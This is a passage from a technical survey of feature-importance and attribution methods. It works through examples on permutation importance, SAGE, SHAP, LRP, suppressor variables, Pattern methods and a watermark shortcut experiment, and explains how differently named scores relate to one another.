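Correlated features now score low, which can understate their importance. In a table with two copies of height, both score 0, as they do under retraining. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing or shuffling pairs of features together and then retraining. When they compared rankings on records of hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant when they shuffled it before training a new model. Presumably the new model could recover much of the same information from features such as the season, so the low score doesn't show that weather has no effect on rentals.

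### Many equally accurate models

All these scores except those based on retraining describe one trained model, and another model may predict equally well in a different way. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) gives the example of a linear model with two identical features. The lasso puts the whole coefficient on one copy and ridge regression divides it equally, but the predictions are the same. If the outcome equals the feature and the variance is 1, the permutation scores are 2 and 0 for the lasso and ½ and ½ for ridge regression. The totals also differ, because the score depends on the square of the coefficient.

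Fisher and colleagues therefore study a whole set of good models. They define a model's reliance on a feature as a ratio:

model reliance = error after shuffling ÷ error before shuffling

A reliance of 1 means that shuffling the feature makes no difference to the error, and 2 means that it doubles the error. They then choose a reference model and a tolerance ε, and consider every model of a given type whose error is at most ε above the reference model's. They call this the Rashomon set, after the 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. "Model class reliance" is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in the set. If even the lowest value is large, every good model of that type relies heavily on the feature. Analysts can drop the feature with little increase in error if even the highest value is close to 1. When the range is wide, a score from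 one model gives little information about the prediction problem.

Fisher and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Outsiders cannot inspect the model, but a public dataset from Broward County, Florida, contains its scores. Using data on 3,373 defendants, they looked for models that predicted the COMPAS score well from age, number of prior offences, whether the charge was a felony, race and sex. They concluded from the range of reliance across these models that race, sex and possible substitutes for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This assumes that at least one of their models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does. COMPAS could also still rely on these factors to some extent, which may be enough to matter in court.

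Finding the range requires searching the set for the models that rely most and least on the feature, and training a few models is not enough. Fisher and colleagues give efficient methods for linear models and some extensions of them, but leave the problem open for neural networks.

### SAGE

Permutation importance removes one feature while all the others stay. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, instead apply the Shapley formula to the model's accuracy. Their method, SAGE, uses the value function

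v(S) = error of the average prediction − error when only the features in S are present

SAGE scores add up to the model's total improvement over always predicting the average. For exclusive-or with squared error, the average prediction is ½ and its error is ¼. Knowing one bit leaves the prediction at ½, and knowing both reduces the error to 0, so the two bits share the improvement equally and each scores ⅛. Permutation importance with the same error measure gives each bit ½, for a total of 1, four times the model's actual improvement. In the lender's perfect linear model, if income and debt are independent, SAGE gives them 9 and 16, which add up to the variance of the outcome.

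Covert and colleagues define SAGE with the conditional value function, which always gives identical features equal scores. The copy of height that the lasso ignores would therefore get half the credit. In practice, they use the interventional value function, so the ignored copy scores 0, but the model is again evaluated on impossible cases.

To compare methods, they drew several thousand sets of features from each of five datasets and trained a model on each set. They then checked whether the total score of the features in a set predicted the model's performance. SAGE's correlations with performance were between 0.49 and 0.99, and those of permutation importance were never more than 0.003 lower. Scores from retraining without one feature did far worse on images of handwritten digits, with a correlation of −0.45, because deleting a single pixel hardly affects a retrained model. SAGE had a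 clearer advantage in picking out the most useful pixels for a new model. Sarpong and Commey warn against choosing features this way in general, since the Shapley axioms don't guarantee that the top-scoring features make the best set.

SAGE needs much more computation than permutation importance, so *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) used it with 10 features but left it out with 50.

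### Averaging SHAP values

Many practitioners get a global score by averaging a feature's absolute SHAP values over the training data. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues interviewed ten machine-learning developers for *Summarize with Caution* (2021). All ten used such averages somewhere in their work, although they knew of some of the pitfalls.

Very different patterns of scores can have the same average. A feature that scores 10 for one person in a hundred and 0 for everyone else averages 0.1, as does a feature that scores 0.1 for everyone. Okeson and colleagues found a real case in a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gain had the third-highest average, 0.73, but was among the three most important features for only 20% of people. Working hours had a lower average, 0.43, but were in the top three for 34%. Capital loss ranked eighth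 by average but second by range, the gap between its highest and lowest scores, because of a few extreme cases.

Seven of the developers then saw four rankings of the features: by average, by range, by range without outliers and by frequency in the top three. Five of them treated disagreements between the rankings as something to investigate, and one traced capital gain's high average to outliers. The developers also became less sure that they understood the model. Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this, because the single ranking had made the developers overconfident. Some doubted that they would have time for four rankings in their daily work.

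No way of summarising SHAP values fixes another problem, which is that the calculation never uses the true outcomes. Suppose an outcome is x + e, where x is a useful feature and e is unpredictable. A third quantity, z, is pure noise. Each of the three is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. There are only four training cases, one for each combination of x and e, and z happens to match e in all four, which has a chance of 1 in 16. A model trained on x and z learns f = x + z and fits the training data perfectly. Its scores are:

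| Score | x | z |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute SHAP value | 1 | 1 |
| Permutation importance, training data | 2 | 2 |
| Permutation importance, test data | 2 | 0 |
| SAGE, test data | 1 | −1 |

The SHAP average correctly shows that the model uses z as much as x. On test data z is already unrelated to the outcome, so shuffling it doesn't change the error on average, and its permutation importance in a finite test set would be near zero. Yet the model's average squared error on test data is 2, while a model that used x alone would have an error of 1. SAGE gives z a negative score because it compares having z with not having it, while permutation importance compares one set of random values with another. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) advises computing accuracy-based scores on test data because noise features can look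 important on training data.

### Conclusions about the data

Scientists often use these scores to learn about the world rather than the model. Ewald and colleagues worked out when a nonzero score proves a statistical association between a feature and the outcome. They distinguish an association that the feature has on its own from one that remains when the other features are known:

| Nonzero score | Association with the outcome | Condition |
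|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | On its own | The feature is independent of the others once the outcome is known |
| Training on the feature alone | On its own | The model is optimal |
| Conditional permutation | Given all the other features | None |
| Retraining without the feature | Given all the other features | Both models are optimal |
| SAGE, conditional version | Given some set of other features, possibly empty | The model is optimal |

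"Optimal" here means that no model could have a lower expected error, measured by squared error or cross-entropy (a standard error measure for predicted probabilities). The results apply to exact scores, so a score estimated from limited data also needs a margin of error.

The condition for permutation importance requires more than independent features. In the exclusive-or example the bits are independent, but once the answer is known, one bit can be worked out from the other. The condition therefore fails, as it should, because neither bit alone helps to predict the answer. Ewald and colleagues also simulated a linear model with two nearly identical features unrelated to the outcome. Training gave them coefficients of 0.36 and −0.36, so their effects cancelled out on real cases. Shuffling either one broke the cancellation, which made both look important.

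A score of zero supports weaker conclusions than a nonzero score, because the model may have missed an association. Even an optimal model for squared error can ignore a feature that affects how widely the outcomes vary but not their average. A zero from conditional permutation, retraining or the conditional version of SAGE can rule out the corresponding association only if the model is optimal for cross-entropy. Permutation importance requires that and independence conditions as well.

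Ewald and colleagues concede that nobody can be certain their model is optimal. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) proves that the errors in retraining and SAGE scores depend on how far the models are from optimal. Nonzero scores from conditional permutation do not require an optimal model, but only if the analyst has modelled the relations between the features correctly. Ewald and colleagues point out that an ordinary statistical test of independence can answer the simpler question of whether a feature on its own is associated with the outcome, without any predictive model.

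## Why one score has several names and one name covers several scores

Authors call these scores importance, attribution, relevance, contribution, saliency, sensitivity or influence. Readers can seldom tell from the name how a score is calculated, because the names come from different fields and authors now use many of them interchangeably.

### Where the words came from

The term "importance" comes from statistics, where the geneticist Sewall Wright proposed a measure of it in 1921. Statisticians who work on regression often speak of "relative importance", meaning each feature's share of what the whole model explains. The software package *relaimpo*, from BHT Berlin, offers six measures of it for linear models.

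"Saliency" comes from the study of vision. *Computational Modelling of Visual Attention* (Itti and Koch, 2001) credits Koch and Ullman with introducing the saliency map in 1985. Their map showed how conspicuous each place in a scene is and was meant to explain where attention goes next. A red dinner jacket among black tuxedos is salient in this sense, whatever the viewer is looking for. The saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues instead depend on the class being scored. If the jacket's pixels had no effect on a network's score for "chandelier", the jacket would be black in the map for that class, however conspicuous it was.

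"Relevance" became common through Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP). Bach and colleagues explain it as a local contribution to the prediction, so they define "relevance" using "contribution", another of these names. Janzing and colleagues use "relevance" for Shapley values, but Huang and Marques-Silva use it for a logical property that Shapley values don't measure.

Individual papers also mix these terms. Simonyan and colleagues set out to rank pixels by their "influence", motivate their method with the "importance" of pixels in a linear model, and call the result "saliency". Smilkov and colleagues call the same gradient map a "sensitivity map", and also use that term for Integrated Gradients, which measures contributions. Ancona and colleagues prefer "attribution" and note that others say "relevance" or "contribution". *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016),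 an early version of the DeepLIFT paper, describes a method for computing "importance scores" that assigns "contribution scores".

Completeness, the property that scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline, also has several names. The DeepLIFT papers call it "summation-to-delta", game theorists call it "efficiency", and Lundberg and Lee call a version of it "local accuracy".

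### Different names for the same numbers

Some methods that sound unrelated give identical scores. Take a small network of ReLUs with no added constants:

output = ReLU( ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) )

At (3, 1) the output is 2. LRP divides this 2 in proportion to the amounts the output unit received, 3 from x1 and −1 from x2, so these are also their scores. The gradient is 1 for x1 and −1 for x2, so gradient times input gives the same scores. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule also give 3 and −1. Integrated Gradients does so because the gradient is constant along the line from the baseline to the input.

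The proof in *Not Just a Black Box* shows why LRP and gradient times input agree. LRP multiplies by a unit's value when it passes relevance down to that unit, then divides by the same value when it passes the relevance to the next layer down. These steps cancel at every intermediate unit, leaving the input's value times the connection weights along each active route, which is gradient times input. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) relies on the same equivalence to place LRP in a common framework with thirteen other methods.

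When units also add constants, known as biases, whether LRP still equals gradient times input in a ReLU network depends on the version of LRP. Ancona and colleagues include the bias in the total that LRP divides by, so the cancellation still works and their proof covers networks with biases. If the total leaves the bias out, the two are equal only for networks without biases. Sarpong and Commey cite Ancona and colleagues but write that the equivalence fails with biases, without the distinction between versions. The earlier two-layer network with a constant of −1 had two sets of LRP scores for this reason, and only one set matched gradient times input.

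The type of unit also matters. A sigmoid unit, which maps any input to a value between 0 and 1, outputs about 0.5 when its input is 0.01. LRP in effect replaces the unit's slope of 0.25 with the ratio of output to input, about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to give meaningful attributions for networks with such units because it concentrated the scores on a few features.

Shapley's formula also has several names. KernelSHAP, for example, returns exactly the Shapley values if it uses every group of features. Regression analysts had their own version long before SHAP. They add the features to a regression one at a time, record how much each one increases the explained variance, and average these increases over all orders. Its name in the *relaimpo* package is "lmg", after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, who described it in 1980. Kruskal's 1987 account is better known, and others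 have reinvented the method since.

Integrated Gradients has an older name too. Sarpong and Commey point out that its formula is the Aumann–Shapley value, a rule for sharing costs. For some functions it agrees with the ordinary Shapley value. If we remove the square from the running example, the function is 2·x1 + x1·x2, and its output at (1, 3) is 5. With a baseline of (0, 0), the two calculations are:

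| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1 · average of (2 + 3a) = 3.5 | 3 · average of a = 1.5 |
| Shapley value | (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5 | (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 |

Here a runs from 0 to 1 along the line. The methods agree whenever the output is linear in each feature with the others held fixed. Restoring the square breaks that condition, and the scores differ.

### One name for different numbers

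These are the scores for the full running example, f(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x1·x2² at (1, 3), with (0, 0) as the baseline where the method needs one:

| Score | x1 | x2 | Higher score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 11 | 6 | x1 | Change in output per unit, for a tiny change |
| Gradient times input | 11 | 18 | x2 | That rate, multiplied by the feature's value |
| Occlusion | 11 | 9 | x1 | Fall in output when the feature alone goes to 0 |
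| Integrated Gradients | 5 | 6 | x2 | Share of the output when both features grow together from 0 |
| Shapley value | 6.5 | 4.5 | x1 | Share of the output, averaged over both orders of adding the features |

A paper could print any of these five rows under the heading "feature importance". Every calculation is correct, but x1 ranks first in three rows and x2 in the other two. x1 scores 11 in three of the rows, but x2's scores in those rows are 6, 18 and 9.

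*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a framework by Han and colleagues that covers all five methods, with KernelSHAP representing the Shapley value. Each method fits a simple model to the original model around an input, but the methods differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure the error of the fit. The framework is useful for comparing methods, but the table shows how much those two choices matter.

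More specific names can be ambiguous too. TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for tree-based models, has two versions that use different value functions and give different scores when features are correlated. GradientSHAP, like Expected Gradients, averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines. In the running example, with baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0), an analyst could use "SHAP values" for either the GradientSHAP scores, 2.5 and 7.5, or the interventional Shapley values, 3.25 and 6.75.

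### Distinctions that matter whatever the label

Importance scores differ partly in the kind of change they consider. A gradient describes the effect of a small change to the input, while occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values compare the input with another one. Gradient times input combines the two, using the slope at the input to estimate the effect of setting a feature to zero.

Scores also differ in whether they keep their sign. The lender's applicant, whose income was below average, had a contribution of −3 from income. An applicant whose income was as far above average would have +3. Taking absolute values makes the two look alike, while averaging the signed scores gives 0 and makes income look irrelevant. The name SmoothGrad covers both signed and unsigned versions. Smilkov and colleagues average the gradients at noisy copies of the input, which gives the gradient of a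 smoothed model. Sarpong and Commey average the absolute values of those gradients, which does not. For f(x) = x² at x = 0, with noise of standard deviation 1, the first version gives 0 and the second about 1.6.

Scores can also measure a feature's effect on either the model's output or its accuracy. In the lender's perfect model, one of income's global scores, the standard deviation of its contributions (3), measures how much income moves the output. Two others, its SAGE score (9) and permutation importance (18), measure how much income affects the model's error.

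Harel and colleagues also classify scores by whether they are local or global and whether they describe the model or the data. Nearly all the scores they list describe models or are global. They found none that explains a single real outcome rather than a model's prediction of it. Such a score would show, for example, which characteristic of a particular man caused his stroke.

They also tried to connect the categories and found that reasonable requirements conflict. One requirement is that a feature's global score should equal the average of its local scores. MCI, which scores a feature by the most it adds to any group of features, doesn't meet this requirement. Suppose either of two blood tests is enough to diagnose patient A, but patient B needs both, and a group of tests is worth 1 if it is enough for a diagnosis and 0 if not. The first test adds at most 1 for each patient, so its average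 local score is 1. If we average over the patients before scoring, one test alone is worth ½ and both are worth 1. The first test then never adds more than ½, so its global score is ½. The Shapley formula meets the requirement because it averages what a feature adds to different groups instead of taking the maximum.

But Shapley scores fail another requirement, that a model which predicts perfectly should give the same scores as the data. If a table lists height in both centimetres and inches, one perfect model may use only the centimetres and another only the inches. The data's scores would have to match both models, so each column would score zero because one of the models ignores it, and height would have no importance. An analyst therefore can't assume that scores for a model also describe the data, or the reverse, though this doesn't show that either kind of score is wrong.

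### Five choices behind a score

Sarpong and Commey propose describing a score by the choices that produced it. Their taxonomy, which covers local scores meant to divide up an output, has five. Examples from the methods above show how much each one can matter:

| Choice | Question it settles | Effect on a score |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | For f = x1 with correlated features, x2 scores 0 (interventional) or 0.4 (conditional) |
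| Reference | Compared with what? | Integrated Gradients gives x1 a score of 5 from (0, 0) and 11 from (0, 3) |
| Path | By what route from the reference to the input? | x1 scores 5 along the straight line and 2 if x1 moves before x2 |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | LIME gives x1 a score of 8 if each removal halves the weight and 6.5 if all weights are equal |
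| Conservation rule | What quantity passes back through the network, and how does it divide? | In the two-layer network with a bias of −1, LRP gives x1 a score of 3 or 1.5 |

Not every method involves all five choices. Integrated Gradients, for instance, requires a reference and a path but no conservation rule. Sarpong and Commey argue that researchers should report the relevant choices alongside any heatmap or ranking, and offer a ten-item checklist.

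The five choices identify a calculation far better than a word like "relevance" does, but a full description would also name at least the output being explained, because the choice of output can change a score completely. Sarpong and Commey assume that the method explains a class score, whereas some researchers explain the class's probability.

### "Weight", "feature" and "attribution"

"Weight" can mean a parameter of the model or a number in an explanation. Simonyan and colleagues use w for both, first for the weights a linear classifier learns in training and then for the derivative of a deep network's class score at one image. The derivative equals the weights in a linear model, but in a deep network it varies from image to image while the parameters stay the same. In the running example, the model's parameters are 2 and 1, which multiply x1 and x1·x2², but the weights in LIME's linear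 model are 8 and 6. Changing one of LIME's weights would make the explanation less accurate but would not affect the model's predictions, as changing a parameter would.

"Feature" can mean an input or a pattern inside the network. In Itti and Koch's models of vision, features are properties such as colour and orientation, and a "feature map" records where each occurs. Researchers also use "feature map" for the grids inside a convolutional network, which Grad-CAM combines. But "feature attribution" usually refers to inputs such as pixels.

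Scores for internal features can look quite different from scores for inputs. Suppose a network computes the running example by forming two internal features, 2·x1 and x1·x2², and adding them. At (1, 3) these features contribute 2 and 9, and there is no interaction to split because the last step is a sum. But we do have to split one when we trace the 9 back to x1 and x2. A method called conductance extends Integrated Gradients to internal units, and the scores of all the units in a layer add up to the same total as the input scores.

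"Attribution" can also assign an output to the training data. *Towards Unified Attribution* argues that research on inputs, training data and internal components has developed separately, with different terms for similar techniques:

| Technique | Input features | Training data | Internal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or alter one item | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Causal tracing |
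| Average over groups | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Use gradients | Saliency maps | Influence functions | Attribution patching |
| Fit a linear model | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

Because the techniques are shared, an improvement in one column may carry over to the others, but the terms are also easier to confuse. An "influence function", for example, estimates how the model would change if training had given one case more or less weight, while "feature influence" concerns the input. Data Shapley and SHAP use the same formula, but the players are training cases in Data Shapley and features in SHAP.

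Feature scores and training-case scores can differ greatly, even for a simple model. Suppose a model has three training cases, with outcomes of 2, 4 and 9, and always predicts their average, 5. It ignores every input feature, so all the feature scores are zero. But without the third case it would predict 3, so leave-one-out gives that case a score of 2.

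## Whether a high score means the feature is informative

A high importance score does not by itself show that a feature carries information about the target, the quantity the model predicts. Even the best possible model may rely heavily on a feature that has no statistical association with the target. Many people nevertheless conclude from a high score that the feature is informative. If a heatmap highlights a brain region, for example, researchers may discuss that region as a correlate of the disease, or even as a cause.

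Haufe and colleagues show this with two features. Let Y be the target, let X2 be noise that is independent of Y, and suppose that

X1 = Y − X2

Suppose X1 = Y − X2, where X2 is noise unrelated to Y. The model f = x1 + x2 then predicts Y perfectly. For example, if Y is 5 and X2 is 3, X1 is 2 and the sum is 5. X2 gets the same weight as X1, although X2 alone is useless for predicting Y. X2 is called a suppressor because adding it removes the noise from X1.

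Suppose that Y and X2 are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. X1 then has a variance of 2. Shuffling X2 raises the model's squared error from 0 to 2, and shuffling X1 raises it to 4. These are the scores for the model, with the local ones taken at X1 = 1 and X2 = 1:

| Score | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| LIME, or Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
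| Interventional Shapley value | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Permutation importance | 4 | 2 |
| *For comparison: correlation with Y* | 0.71 | 0 |

Trusting only the top-ranked features does not avoid the problem in general, even though X1 scores at least as high as X2 in every row. Suppose four sensors each record Y plus the same noise, with tiny errors of their own, and a fifth sensor records only the noise. The best model averages the first four and subtracts the fifth, so the weights are about ¼ for each of those four and −1 for the fifth. If Y and the noise have variances of 1, permutation importance is about 0.25 for each informative sensor and 2 for the suppressor.

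Haufe and colleagues also give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. If a typical healthy reading is 115 at age 30 and 135 at age 70, a reading of 135 is suspicious in a 30-year-old but normal in a 70-year-old. A good model therefore needs to use the patient's age, and at any blood pressure it predicts a lower risk for older patients. Someone who took age's score as a fact about the disease might conclude that ageing protects against it, even though the disease is equally common at every age.

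### The argument against current methods

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2023), Wilming, Budding and colleagues proposed that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. Haufe and colleagues build on this with the "statistical association property". A scoring method has this property if every feature whose score differs from zero by more than chance would produce is associated with the target on its own. The property doesn't require every associated feature to get a nonzero score, so a method that gave every feature a score of zero would also have it. Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary but not sufficient.

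The April 2026 revision of their paper argues as follows:

1. Accurate models often rely on suppressors.
2. Popular scoring methods give suppressors nonzero scores, so they lack the statistical association property.
3. The purposes for which people commonly use explanations all require this property.
4. Popular methods therefore cannot reliably serve those purposes.

Haufe and colleagues say that suppressors are common in real data. In photographs, suppressors might include the lighting, the weather or an object that partly covers the thing to be recognised. Haufe and colleagues do not estimate how often models depend on such features, but their claim is believable because the mechanism is ordinary.

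*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) proves mathematically that several popular methods lack the property. Its example has two classes and two features. Only one feature differs between the classes, but its noise is correlated with the noise in the other, the suppressor. The paper derives formulas for the scores of the best classifier and finds that gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients, permutation importance and both the interventional and conditional versions of SHAP give the suppressor a nonzero score. Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision, also change the suppressor. The paper acknowledges that the model is linear and that real suppressors are seldom perfectly uncorrelated with the target. But the property has to hold in every case, so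 one counterexample is enough to show that a method lacks it.

The claim about purposes is more open to dispute. Haufe and colleagues consider three purposes: checking models and data, scientific discovery, and finding out what to change to get a different outcome. A doctor checking a model against medical knowledge might reject a good model because age has a high score. A scientist might spend time on a suppressor, believing it is linked to a disease. Changing a suppressor would not change the real outcome, even if it changed the model's output.

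### Purposes that require crediting a suppressor

A defender of the usual scores can reply that a score describing the model should be nonzero for a suppressor, because the model uses it. In the example above, removing X2 raises the squared error from 0 to 0.5, since the best prediction from X1 alone is x1/2. A hospital that stopped recording age would likewise lose accuracy. Haufe and colleagues themselves mention developers who want to find every feature a model uses so that they can remove the rest. A method with the statistical association property would give X2 a score of zero, and a developer who relied on that score would remove a feature the model needs.

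Checking models can also require information about suppressors and, unlike removing unused features, is one of the three purposes in their argument. Suppose that at a new hospital the noise affects X1 only half as much, so that X1 = Y − ½·X2. The old model now outputs Y + ½·X2, and its squared error rises from 0 to 0.25. An engineer looking for the fault would want to know that the model relies on X2. Chen and colleagues would call a score that reflects this reliance true to the model rather than true to the data.

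"Informative" can also mean that a feature is associated with the target on its own, or that it is associated with the target given the other features. Ewald and colleagues distinguish these two associations and point out that no single score can reveal both. X2 is uninformative on its own, but anyone who knows X1 can use X2 to work out Y exactly. A doctor might want to know which biomarkers are associated with a disease on their own, or which ones must be measured to get the best prediction, and a suppressor would be included only for the second purpose.

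The statistical association property can prevent discoveries. In the exclusive-or example, a method with the property must give both bits a score of zero, although together they determine the answer. Haufe and colleagues illustrate scientific discovery with a disease that depends on a complex interaction between unknown genetic factors. If two genes interacted like the two bits, no method with the property could find either of them.

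The argument is more persuasive for protected characteristics such as sex. Wilming, Budding and colleagues describe a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A model can use sex to correct for this difference. A clinician who sees sex listed as an important feature may then wrongly conclude that it is linked to the disease.

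Removing the characteristic can even make the predictions depend on it more. Suppose X2 in the first example is a protected characteristic. The model's output, x1 + x2, equals Y, which is independent of X2. The model therefore satisfies demographic parity, which requires predictions to be statistically independent of the protected characteristic. Raskutti and colleagues treat this as one of several ways in which such a characteristic can be irrelevant. If the developer deletes X2 and retrains, the best model is x1/2, whose output has a correlation of −0.71 with X2. A high score for sex therefore does not show that predictions differ between men and women, but it would still matter to an auditor enforcing a rule against using sex as an input.

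So the statistical association property is necessary for some common purposes but not all. It is necessary when someone treats a score as evidence that a feature predicts the target on its own, as the clinician does here. The criticism of current methods is correct for such readers.

A simple remedy is to test each feature's association with the target separately and compare the result with the feature's score. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature salience* that this distinguishes informative features the model uses from those it ignores, and suppressors from features that play no role. The exclusive-or bits would look like suppressors here, so a high score without an association still needs investigation.

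### Pattern methods

Haufe and others proposed a different remedy in 2014, for linear models of brain-imaging data. Their Pattern approach replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, a measure of how much the two vary together:

score of feature j = Cov(xⱼ, f(x))

For a linear model, this equals the covariance matrix of the features multiplied by the weights. In the first example X1 has a variance of 2, X2 has a variance of 1 and their covariance is −1. Both weights are 1, so the scores are:

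X1: 2·1 + (−1)·1 = 1

X2: (−1)·1 + 1·1 = 0

The suppressor's score is zero because the output no longer contains any of the noise that X2 measures.

This depends on the model having removed the noise. The weaker model x1/2 does not use X2, but its output still contains the noise. Its Pattern scores are 1 for X1 and −½ for X2, so X2 has a nonzero score even though it has no association with Y. Haufe and colleagues therefore say that Pattern methods have the statistical association property only under certain conditions. For exclusive-or, the Pattern scores of both bits are zero.

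Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extended the idea to single predictions of nonlinear models. Their method, PatternLocal, works in three steps:

1. Fit a linear model around the input with a method such as LIME.
2. Take real cases from the training data and give more weight to those near the input.
3. Over these weighted cases, divide each feature's covariance with the linear model's output by the variance of that output. A small added constant can keep the result stable.

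The third step uses the linear model's output because, as Gjølbye and colleagues note, using the true outcome would explain the task instead of the model.

They illustrate it with two signals, s1 and s2, and a disturbance d, all independent. The features are x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d, and the class depends on whether s1·s2 is positive or negative. The classifier can recover the product as

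f = (x1 − x3)·(x2 + x3)

At s1 = 2 and s2 = −1, the gradient is −1 for x1, 2 for x2 and 3 for x3, so the suppressor, x3, has the highest score. But the disturbance cancels out in the linear model with these weights, because −x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3 simplifies to −s1 + 2·s2. If the signals have variances of 1, the PatternLocal scores are −0.2 for x1, 0.4 for x2 and 0 for x3.

This calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood, the weighted cases scatter almost equally in all directions, and the method returns scores nearly proportional to the original weights, including the suppressor's. The neighbourhood therefore has to be wide enough to capture how the features vary together. In Gjølbye and colleagues' simulation of this example, the suppressor's average score was close to zero.

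Gjølbye and colleagues also tested PatternLocal on artificial images in which the class depended on small block shapes placed over noise. When the noise was smooth, background pixels could act as suppressors. PatternLocal located the shapes much better than the other attribution methods when the class depended on an interaction between two shapes, or when the shapes moved and rotated. But for moving shapes in smooth noise, two simple edge-detection filters that don't use the model did as well or better. They attribute this to the shapes' sharp outlines. They tuned every method's settings on images with known correct answers, which makes the comparison fair but is rarely possible in practice. PatternLocal also needs training data near the input, and images in which the same position has a similar meaning, as in standardised medical scans.

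### A remedy that needs causal knowledge

Because Pattern misses interactions such as exclusive-or, Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, look for a way to keep interactions while removing suppressors. Their main example is a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Blood glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise

where C is the amount of carbohydrate eaten and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes. Leaving out the noise, a reading of 133 fits a diabetic patient with an intake of 20 and a healthy patient with an intake of 120. Given the reading, more carbohydrate makes diabetes less likely, so ordinary Shapley values show high intake as evidence against diabetes. That is correct as a prediction, but a reader could take it to mean that a large breakfast protects against the disease.

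The cc-Shapley method changes how the calculation treats features that are already present. When it evaluates carbohydrate with glucose present, it treats the glucose level as set from outside, so that glucose no longer creates an association between carbohydrate and diabetes. Carbohydrate then scores zero, and the method credits glucose with the benefit of knowing carbohydrate. For exclusive-or, each bit still scores ¼ when the answer is 1, even though neither bit is associated with the answer on its own. The method therefore lacks the statistical association property in this case. Martin and Haufe's proof that uninformative features score zero assumes that such exact cancellations do not occur. They acknowledge that considering one feature at a time is not enough, which supports the objection to requiring the property for every purpose.

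A method can also give an informative feature a score with the wrong sign. In simulated data where a high body mass index raised the risk of diabetes, its ordinary Shapley values suggested that it lowered the risk, because the calculation also included glucose and average blood sugar. The statistical association property would not rule out this error, since body mass index is associated with diabetes. The cc-Shapley values had the expected sign, but calculating them requires a diagram of what causes what, which analysts seldom have.

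### The watermark experiment

An uninformative feature might score highly even if it is not a suppressor. In 2019, Lapuschkin and others used Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) on a classifier of horses and cars, and the heatmap highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class. The case became a standard example of how heatmaps can expose a shortcut. Clark and colleagues tested whether the watermark would have appeared in the heatmap anyway.

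They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and trained convolutional networks under three conditions. In the "confounded" condition, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the "balanced" condition it appeared on half of each, and in the third it never appeared. They trained 25 networks per condition, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

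Classification results confirmed that the conditions had taught the networks different things. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a network ranks a random dog above a random cat as more likely to be a dog:

| Training condition | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
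| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded networks did best when the watermark was a useful clue and much worse when it was not, so they had learned to rely on it.

Clark and colleagues then prepared every test image with and without the watermark and computed heatmaps with five methods: Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, two versions of LRP, and Deconvolution (the "deconvnet" mentioned earlier). They took the absolute value of each pixel's score, then divided the average in the watermark's area by the average for the whole image. The ratio was typically about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, whichever condition the network came from.

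The presence of a watermark in the test image explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been a clue or a neutral mark in training explained only 2% to 3%. The heatmaps therefore differed little between networks that had learned the shortcut and networks that had not. A second experiment, which brightened or darkened photographs of animals and vehicles, gave similar results for every method except Deconvolution.

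Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly reflect how conspicuous part of an image is, and that what the network learned has a negligible effect on them. They then reversed the colour coding, so that high numbers meant dark pixels, and retrained the networks. The pictures looked the same and the classification results were similar, but the watermark now lowered the ratio for GradientSHAP and one version of LRP, and for Integrated Gradients in the two conditions where training included watermarks. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still gave the watermark high scores.

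A defender of the methods can partly explain this reversal by the baseline. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's value, so it tends to favour pixels with high values. The same baseline may explain another result that Clark and colleagues count against the methods. For a confounded network, a missing watermark is evidence of a cat, but the methods did not highlight the watermark's area when it was missing. An all-zero baseline has no watermark either, so the watermark's absence is not a difference from the baseline that the method could score.

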